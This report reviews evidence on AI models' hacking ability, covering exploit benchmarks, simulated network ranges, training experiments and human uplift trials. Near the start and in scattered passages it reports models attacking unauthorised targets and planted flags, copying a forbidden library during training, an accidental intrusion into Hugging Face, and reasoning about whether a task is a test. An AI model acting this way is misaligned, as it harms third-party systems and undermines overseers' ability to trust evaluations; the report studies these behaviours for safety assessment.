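OpenAI later tested whether models would cheat in this way. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a supporting system that was not an authorised target. Reaching this flag took substantial work, comparable to solving some of ExploitGym's easier tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the off-limits targets in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

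OpenAI chose tasks on which honest attempts would nearly always fail, told the models to develop exploits, and ran them in a simulated environment without its production safeguards. The 56% therefore doesn't estimate how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's figures for Sol also vary. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives 48.2%. All of these sources give zero for Astra, which solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

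Astra's result is encouraging because OpenAI did not create training tasks to match this test. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that this training carried over. But OpenAI acknowledges that the test covered only two planted services. Astra's written reasoning was also often about how the test worked, mainly whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that treats a task as a possible test may behave differently elsewhere, and OpenAI says that results affected by such reasoning can be treated much like contaminated ones.

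The same OpenAI system card includes a separate, less reassuring test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the environment, so Astra could not reach any real systems. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

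Clear instructions seem to help a lot. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the scaffold and standing instructions from its public products could reduce attacks on surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. But even a low attack rate matters when a developer runs very many attempts.

### Is the training to blame?

These results are already a problem for testing, whatever caused the behaviour. On tasks as hard as those in OpenAI's test, a small amount of undetected cheating could make the score misleading. If a model solves 1.3% of tasks legitimately and gets the flag by cheating in another 1.3%, half of its recorded successes are false. Testers therefore need to check how an agent reached the answer and keep it away from systems outside the test.

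OpenAI's planted-flag test measured only how finished models behaved, so linking that behavior to training requires separate evidence. The best evidence comes from the technical report, for which OpenAI reviewed the models' training. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly, and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Probing of systems outside the task also became more common in at least one of those runs.

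This makes it plausible that mistaken labels taught the models to look for unauthorised routes to an answer. However, a rise in cheating during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, because the models were also becoming more capable and may have found more shortcuts as a result. Most of the cheating was fairly mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to look for shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide which shortcuts count as cheating.

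It is even less clear that hacking exercises or one-bit labels were the cause. The library was copied in a programming task. Muzsai and colleagues' models also exploited partial credit, so replacing a binary label with a more detailed reward would not necessarily help. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same hacking tasks, one with a verifier that accepts stolen flags and one with a verifier that rejects them. Both copies would then take OpenAI's planted-flag test. Training a third copy on programming tasks with an equally lax verifier would help show whether the hacking content mattered.

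Astra is evidence that extensive reinforcement learning does not have to produce a model that takes the planted flag. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several changes, including more careful and consistent grading during RL and different initial training data. Because OpenAI made these changes together, the comparison with Sol cannot show how much of the improvement came from better grading.

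## Does this training still help a model that is already capable?

A small amount of hacking practice seems to help little, at least on hard puzzles, if a model has already had extensive training as an agent. Larger amounts may still help, especially with turning a known flaw into a working exploit. But general progress in coding and reasoning can also produce large gains, and developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate the two effects.

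### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss a better hacker

In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who knew how to run RL and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

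The researchers used OpenAI's RL methods to train gpt-oss on 264 CTF puzzles, some at school level, some at university level and some with no assigned level. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and used Cybench to decide when to stop training. The model could search the web and run commands on a machine with security tools installed. To stop it looking up answers, the researchers blocked the sites that carried solutions, any page that contained a puzzle's flag, and most pages that named the puzzle. They saw no cheating through the browser.

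The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but within the error bars. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. Without hints, every model scored zero on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack needs many linked steps.

Wallace and colleagues then had gpt-oss imitate successful transcripts from a forerunner of o3, first in the original wording and then reworded by gpt-oss. They also had it propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these additions gained more than four percentage points. By extending a curve fitted to their results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set, a number that would be practical only in private.

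The same team ran a parallel experiment in biology, where scores rose substantially. Most of that improvement came from removing the model's refusals and training it to browse the web, and neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the security exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

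Wallace and colleagues report that most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. The researchers were not surprised that a little more practice on puzzles failed to fix these problems, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent.

The paper also lists reasons why a determined attacker might do better. The training set was small and uneven, with plenty of cryptography but no real zero-days. The scaffold was basic, and other researchers have had better results by dividing an attack among several agents. Further training on security texts might have added knowledge that RL could not.

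The choice of measure could also have hidden a real improvement. The error bars are for pass@12, but RL mostly makes models more reliable, which pass@12 barely reflects. If training raised the success rate on a puzzle from 20% to 60%, pass@1 would triple, but pass@12 would rise only from 93% to almost 100%. The zeros on the cyber ranges are also hard to interpret, because a model could get better at several steps of an attack and still never complete the whole attack.

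### Why did the small models gain so much more?

The largest Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo models solved about 50% more puzzles after training, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. The conflict is smaller for professional puzzles, where the largest Cyber-Zero model solved only five more, a gain that could be due to chance. Its clear gains were on school and university puzzles. OpenAI trained its model on puzzles at those levels, so it did not report the trained model's scores on them. Neither experiment provides good evidence of a gain on professional puzzles.

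The small models also had lower starting scores, but this explains less than one might expect. Among the Qwen3 models in Cyber-Zero, the weakest solved 32 more puzzles after training and the strongest solved 37 more. Models with high starting scores can also improve. Gemma 4 31B already solved more than half of SEC-bench before CyberForge's training and still improved a good deal. gpt-oss had little room to improve on the school puzzles but plenty on the professional ones.

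Learning agent habits better explains the largest gains. Before training, the software-repair model that started from zero failed to follow instructions, and the smallest Qwen3 model often got stuck in loops. gpt-oss had fewer such problems to fix because OpenAI had already trained it to use tools. But habits don't explain all of the improvement, since escaping loops probably accounts for less than a third of the largest Cyber-Zero model's gain.

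The amount of data probably was not decisive on its own. CTF-Dojo improved the Qwen3 models with transcripts from 274 puzzles, almost the same number as OpenAI's 264. More data also does not guarantee a bigger gain. Li and colleagues used about 17 times as many transcripts as Cyber-Zero to train a newer and stronger Qwen model, which gained 6.9 percentage points on the university set, compared with 8.9 for Cyber-Zero's largest model.

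Narrow data is a more plausible cause. OpenAI trained the model on easier puzzles and tested it on harder ones, whereas RL has produced its largest gains on new examples of tasks a model has practised. If Wallace and colleagues had held out a random selection of the 264 exercises for testing, they might have found a larger improvement, but that result would have been less useful for judging the danger of releasing the model.

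The teacher may also matter. The Qwen3 models learned from a stronger solver, with help from human write-ups. The forerunner of o3 may have had less to teach gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already put through similar training.

The most likely explanation is a combination of the harder test, the habits gpt-oss already had and the narrow practice set. None of the experiments separates these causes. Separating them would require giving the same exercises to models at different stages of general training and testing them all on the same puzzles.

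### Can general progress explain the leap?

If gpt-oss lacked general agent skill, then better general training should also make models better at hacking. Anthropic gave this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, this ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Anthropic did not explicitly train for it. The model also improved at command-line work, scoring 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 16.6 points more than Claude Opus 4.6.

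The UK's AISI has been more cautious, although press reports differ on this. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI as saying that further increases could follow quickly if hacking ability is emerging as a by-product of general gains. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* leaves out the "if" and presents the by-product explanation as AISI's view. The conditional version is easier to defend because AISI's tests measure what models can do and don't show how they acquired the skill.

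AISI has some evidence that hacking and programming ability grow together. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of security task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. General progress could explain the similar rates, but so could developers adding practice tasks in both subjects.

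Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's trend for security tasks, but adding it to METR's software results shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The improvement was clear in exploit development. It was harder to tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because its release coincided with a surge in spending on looking for them.

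Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, argues that a spike in one skill usually comes from targeted RL, and suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on attack tasks. The post is openly speculative, and Beren had no inside information. But the mechanism is plausible, because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. A model that can already program well will also succeed at some attacks by itself, which gives RL something to reinforce.

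A stronger model has less room to improve on easy puzzles, but it can start learning from hard tasks on which a weaker model would never earn a reward. The result for gpt-oss could therefore be a poor guide to how similar training would affect a model like Mythos Preview.

Still, a model's test scores can jump suddenly without targeted training. When a test counts only complete exploits, moderate improvements at each step can add up to a large gain in the score.

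Direct training does not guarantee a lead in every kind of hacking. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which includes GPT-5.3-Codex, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came second to Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Finding flaws in code is only part of attacking a network, so this result is weak evidence of whether the training achieved its purpose.

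Beren also predicted that other developers, and people working with open models, could probably match Mythos Preview within a year if they built similar practice tasks. By October 2026, *MiMo-V2.6* reported that Xiaomi's larger model scored 17.8% on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview had scored 17.5% in May, though the test conditions may have differed. This result fits Beren's theory, but it does not rule out the alternative, because the Xiaomi model's score on DeepSWE, a coding test, also rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the same RL run.

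### A model that skipped the hacking lessons

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides the best evidence for general progress. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says that it intentionally avoided training both this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 was nevertheless far better at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the two with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

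| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw and at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: number of complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: number of complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

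Opus 5 almost caught up with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, where the model has to find an unknown flaw in open-source software without any clues about where it is. In the Firefox test, where the model starts with known crashes and has to turn one into an exploit, Opus 5 closed only about 55% of the gap between its predecessor and Mythos 5.

AISI found little difference between Opus 5 and the two Mythos models in attacks on small company networks with weak security. An early version of Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in eight of ten attempts. Deliberate hacking practice therefore seems unnecessary for finding flaws or moving through a poorly defended network.

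The shortfall in exploit development is harder to explain. Opus 5 matched or beat the Mythos-class models on many tests of coding and office work, so a general lack of ability does not obviously explain it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi attributes part of the gap to the decision to avoid cyber training. That may be right, but the models could also differ in size or in other parts of their training. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. The gap has persisted, with Anthropic reporting that Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

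Opus 5 could have learned about security even though it was "not deliberately trained on cyber tasks." Anthropic trained it on public web pages, which include a great deal about security, and on synthetic data from other models. Ordinary programming practice also involves tracking down crashes and memory errors, and many exploits start from such bugs.

### Trying to remove the skill

Anthropic tried to lower the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, while sparing its other skills. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. The effect was modest, since according to Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, while its general ability was higher.

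Opus 4.7 could still hack about as well as the model before it, despite the effort during training to reduce that ability. The effort may have cancelled out an increase that general progress would otherwise have brought, or the upgrade may not have improved hacking much anyway. We would need the score of a copy trained without the reduction to tell which.

Removing the relevant material before a model first learns it might work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other skills. For their largest models, the filtering made learning medicine take about 7,000 times as much computing. Only reducing the material may achieve very little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's initial training, but Wallace and colleagues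 found that its biology scores were about as high as its general ability would predict.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than medicine because it overlaps more with programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as an example of a skill that is highly valuable for legitimate work but can also be misused in cyberattacks. A filter could remove exploit write-ups and CTF solutions, but a model that has learned how programs use memory could still derive some of the missing techniques. A filter strict enough to prevent that might also make the model worse at finding and fixing bugs, a skill customers pay for.

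### What the private training mixtures hide

Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview and Beren's theory are hard to compare because the comparison depends on what counts as training for hacking. Repairing a memory error would teach a model how such errors work, but a developer could record the task as programming. Without the list of tasks, nobody outside the company can tell how much such practice a model had, or check a statement that it had none.

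The size of the effect is even harder to establish. Even when a developer publishes its training mixture, as Xiaomi did, measuring the effect requires a matching run without the security tasks. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss comes closest to such a comparison, but it added a small set of exercises to a finished model from 2025, so it cannot show what happens when a developer includes thousands of real vulnerabilities in the main training of a much stronger model.

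## Do scores on exercises predict success against real software and networks?

Exercise scores separate strong models from weak ones, but they predict little about how a strong model will do against well-defended software. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench's professional puzzles. When Wang and colleagues gave the same two models the 898 real vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

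### What an exercise leaves out

A hacking puzzle has a flaw planted in it, so an agent that gets stuck should keep looking. Real software may have no exploitable flaw, so an agent also has to judge when to give up. ExploitGym has some of this uncertainty, because some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable. It solved only 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, but it spent an average of $3.40 per task instead of $21.76. Each success cost about $440 with Opus 4.7 and $1,300 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker with thousands of possible targets might prefer Opus 4.7 despite its lower score.

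Someone solving a puzzle also knows what to look for, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to work out which machines hold anything valuable and how to get it out.

Most puzzles also have no defenders, while on a live network a small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps has an independent 2% chance of alerting a defender, the intruder gets through unnoticed 52% of the time. At 5% per step, that falls to 19%.

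Defenders matter much less to someone developing an exploit than to someone breaking into a network, because the developer can work on a private copy of the software. A test without defenders is therefore fairly realistic for exploit development, but much less so for breaking into a network.

### From a crash to a working exploit

CyberGym uses real flaws but tests only whether an agent can trigger them. The best agents in the original paper by Wang and colleagues succeeded about 20% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 83% in April 2026. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the two figures are not directly comparable because the paper used a sample of 300 tasks and Anthropic ran all 1,507. The sampling probably explains little of such a large gap, though.

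The early agents could do harm despite their 20% score, because an agent that usually fails can still find real flaws if someone runs it on enough software. Besides its 34 zero-days, the same project found 18 patches that had not fully repaired the original flaw.

In ExploitGym, the agent starts with a flaw it can already trigger, which is where CyberGym's tasks end, and has to exploit it. The tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To succeed, the agent has to recover a protected flag, and a second agent, acting as a judge, has to confirm from the transcript that the attack used the intended flaw. On 58 transcripts that human experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and another on 56.

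The main results came from systems with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then reran each model's successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Exploits with defences off | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the attacks, although the table probably exaggerates their effect. A model that solved a task by luck might have failed a second attempt even without the defences. The reruns also left out tasks that a model had failed the first time but might have solved on another try. Still, Mythos Preview's 45 successes with the defences on are 5% of the full test, compared with 17.5% when they were off.

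The time limit lowered some models' scores. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, and it solved more when Wang and colleagues allowed six. But Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half-hour.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of a revised 869-task version, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI removed the time limit for both models, so part of the improvement since May could come from the longer runs. OpenAI says the change made little difference because both models work quickly.

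All of the leading scores also depend on access that ordinary users lack, because Wang and colleagues tested the models with the developers' filters off. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent had run any commands. None of the remaining attempts got as far as developing an exploit. The researchers used their standard instructions, so this does not show how well the filters would work against someone trying to get around them.

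*ExploitBench* is smaller, with 41 known flaws in V8, but it keeps Chrome's usual defences on and records how far each attack gets. One of those defences is a sandbox, which confines the damage from a flaw to a limited area of memory. The agent receives the patch that repaired the flaw, much as a real attacker can study a published patch while some users have yet to install it. In the main comparison, *ExploitBench* counted the furthest stage each model reached in three runs per flaw:

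| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 triggered about two-thirds as many flaws as Mythos Preview but never got outside the sandbox. A test that counted only crashes would have made the two models look much closer than they were. More time would probably not have closed the gap, because the weaker models often stopped well before the 300-turn limit. A different scaffold helped only slightly; GPT-5.5 completed one exploit with OpenAI's own Codex.

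ExploitBench doesn't test all the work needed to turn a complete exploit into a usable attack. An attacker would still have to add a harmful payload, hide it from security software and make it reliable without knowing exactly which version of the software the victim runs.

### A perfect score and twenty newer flaws

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI gave it five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt ended with the model running its own code. Astra therefore succeeded at least once on every flaw, but it may have failed many individual attempts.

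OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra may have learned about old vulnerabilities during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected this as an unintended route, but ExploitBench's verifier checks what the attack achieved, not which flaw it used.

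Remembering old flaws is a broader problem than memorising the answers to a test. This knowledge is part of a model's real ability because it helps against a company that has fallen behind on its updates. But it doesn't help against software whose maintainers have fixed every flaw the model remembers.

*ExploitBench*, released in May, looked for signs of memorisation. It mostly saw models reuse general techniques, as a human expert would, and did not see them copy published exploits. The verifier also changes the layout of the program's memory between checks, which defeats many copied attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Mythos Preview built a nearly deterministic exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. One of the benchmark's authors had considered the same approach and dismissed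 it as too complex.

To reduce the effect of contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports on Astra's launch page that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% in a run with fewer limits.

Contamination can't be assumed to explain the whole fall from 100% to 39.0%. The newer test covers official releases of Chrome as well as V8, and some of the flaws it includes may not allow an attacker to run code at all.

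The two percentages also seem to be calculated differently. Since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the new score is probably an average over repeated attempts, whereas the old one took the best of five. If Astra had a 39% chance of exploiting each new flaw on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them. If it always exploited certain flaws and never the others, extra attempts would not raise its score. It is unclear from the published scores which case is closer to the truth, so the effect of contamination could be large or quite small.

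The newer flaws are more useful for comparing the two models. On the old set, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, while on the new set Astra scored more than three times Sol's better result. During the new test, Astra also found and exploited two zero-days, which it could not have learned about from published reports.

Cheng and colleagues tested models' ability to attack smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They selected 12 attacks reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so recall of published attacks is unlikely to explain the results. Each model had eight attempts at reproducing the attacks in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. That gap exaggerates the difference in skill, because missing one valuable contract can reduce a model's total by millions.

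### Simulated company networks

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out a whole chain of attacks on a network. AISI's range *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The newer version also completed *Cooling Tower*, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts.

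AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and expected it to resist attack for some time. They followed good security practice and did not plant a way in, so the agents had no guarantee that one existed.

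The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

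GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76–100% for its success rate on this network. The interval doesn't apply to other networks, because every run attacked the same one. A model that can find one way into a particular network may find it in every run.

The range was also easier than a real company in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. At a real company, an intruder who generated a lot of detectable activity over five hours might be stopped before reaching the end. But many companies have weaker security than Zero Energy, and some have nobody watching at night.

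AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models could do for someone who got past those safeguards or had a similarly capable model without them. Ordinary customers might not be able to repeat the attack. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

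The evidence that agents can get into company networks includes a real break-in as well as a simulation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but this happened by accident during testing, and it doesn't provide a success rate.

### Attacks on real products

OpenAI classifies Astra's cyber capability as "Critical". A model can qualify by finding zero-days and building working exploits for them in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. To test this, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and told it to work out for itself how to break into them. Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

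After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI reports that the finished exploit could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

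These attacks involved no planted flaw or supplied crash, and the final browser target was the version the public uses. They are the strongest evidence so far that success on exploit tests carries over to real software.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture. Irregular is a security company that tests AI models, and OpenAI worked with it on this evaluation. Its FrontierCyber test sets 226 challenges on current software and hardware, without planted flaws. It sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be:

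| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks on evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database and a modern phone. But it solved none of the seven elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser exploit worked with the sandbox switched off, so an attacker would have needed another exploit to take over an ordinary user's computer.

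That result is compatible with OpenAI's browser result because the test conditions differed. OpenAI ran a large team of agents on each target for many hours, with source code and web access. Irregular tested many targets in environments without public internet access. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened", and neither names its targets, because the flaws may still be unpatched. Together, the results suggest that Astra can break some well-defended products when it has enough time and help from other agents, but not reliably. The published tests cover one browser and one operating system, so deciding whether Astra meets the "many" in OpenAI's threshold still involves some judgement.

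The evasion score may matter most for attacks on live networks. Astra improved greatly at finding flaws and linking the stages of an attack, but it was no better than Sol at avoiding detection. This evidence is limited because there are only 22 short tasks across three subjects, but it is consistent with the usual success label, which ignores stealth.

### Do the same models lead?

Large differences between models tend to show up on every kind of test. Astra beats Sol at reverse engineering, exploit development, multi-stage attacks and Zero Energy. Smaller differences are less dependable, as the two strongest models of spring 2026 illustrate. Their scores on AISI's expert puzzles and its first round of The Last Ones come from the news site gentic.news:

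| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert CTF tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, first round | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ExploitGym, using the intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
| ExploitGym, using any flaw | 226 | 210 |
| ExploitGym, Linux kernel only | 12 | 22 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 18 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the CTF puzzles, but Mythos Preview was far ahead at building complete browser exploits, a difference the CTF scores did not reveal. Epoch AI adds that many of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, which hid the gap until ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

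The result also depends on which successes are counted. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym shrinks from 37 tasks to 16 when exploiting any flaw counts, because GPT-5.5 more often succeeded through a flaw other than the one it was given. Those successes are just as useful to an attacker. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, the hardest of the three targets.

A low exercise score may be more informative than a high one. The open-weight model gpt-oss, which trailed o3 on professional puzzles, also scored zero on OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints. But when models solve nearly every puzzle, their scores don't indicate which one could exploit a current browser or get through a defended network.

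None of this shows that CTF practice produced the leading models' ability. Astra and Sol differ in both their initial training data and their reinforcement learning, and so do models from different companies. No published test of a frontier model compares otherwise identical copies with and without CTF training. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss came closest, but its scores of zero on the ranges could hide a small benefit. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on cyber tasks, scored 22.0% on ExploitGym in OpenAI's comparison, against 28.4% for Mythos 5. Hacking practice may account for some of that gap, but a model evidently does not need much such practice to attack real software.

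## Have real attackers become more effective?

Some attackers have almost certainly become faster and able to attack more victims at once, but nobody has measured how much more they achieve because of AI. Controlled experiments found little benefit or were inconclusive, and they used models that are now out of date. The documented attacks are more impressive, but most of what is known about them comes from companies that sell AI models.

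### What would the attacker have done anyway?

A model's uplift to an attacker is what the attacker achieves with it minus what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Suppose a gang breaks into ten companies with a model's help and would have broken into eight with only its old tools. The uplift is two companies, even if the model wrote every command in all ten attacks.

How much a model helps attackers depends on what they would use without it. An attacker who loses access to one model might use another, download a ready-made tool or hire someone. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methods of human uplift studies, which measure how AI changes people's performance relative to a status quo. Comparing a new model with a search engine measures how much AI helps in total, while comparing it with last year's chatbot measures only what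 the newer model adds, which may be much less.

Benchmark scores don't measure uplift because benchmarks test a model without an attacker using it. A model that can exploit a difficult flaw doesn't help someone who already has a working exploit for it, and it may not help a novice much if they don't know what to ask for.

Counting incidents doesn't measure uplift either. The count includes attacks that would have happened without AI, and it rises when investigators get better at noticing AI use. It could also stay flat while uplift was large, if attackers used the time they saved to go after richer targets.

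We can only guess how a particular real attack would have gone without the model. A randomised trial avoids this guesswork by giving the model to one group of people and comparing their results with those of a similar group who don't have it.

### Experiments with and without a model

Few such experiments on hacking exist. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 volunteers at Meta, half of them experts in offensive security. Each had an hour to attack a practice system using search engines, then an hour to attack a different system using both search engines and Meta's Llama 3 405B. RAND's trial of 157 people used leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues), 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, some with code written by models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

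| Participants and help | Change for novices | Change for more skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| 62 Meta volunteers, Llama 3 405B | 22% more phases completed | 6% fewer phases completed |
| 157 people, leading models of 2025 | 18 points more likely to finish the easiest challenge | 5 points more likely |
| 38 novices, AI-written code | 0.88 more steps completed per task | – |

Only the third experiment showed a clear statistically significant benefit, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71 extra steps. But when Che and colleagues analysed the tasks separately and combined the results, the benefit was no longer significant. In that analysis, a randomly chosen participant with the code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it, with an interval of 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference.

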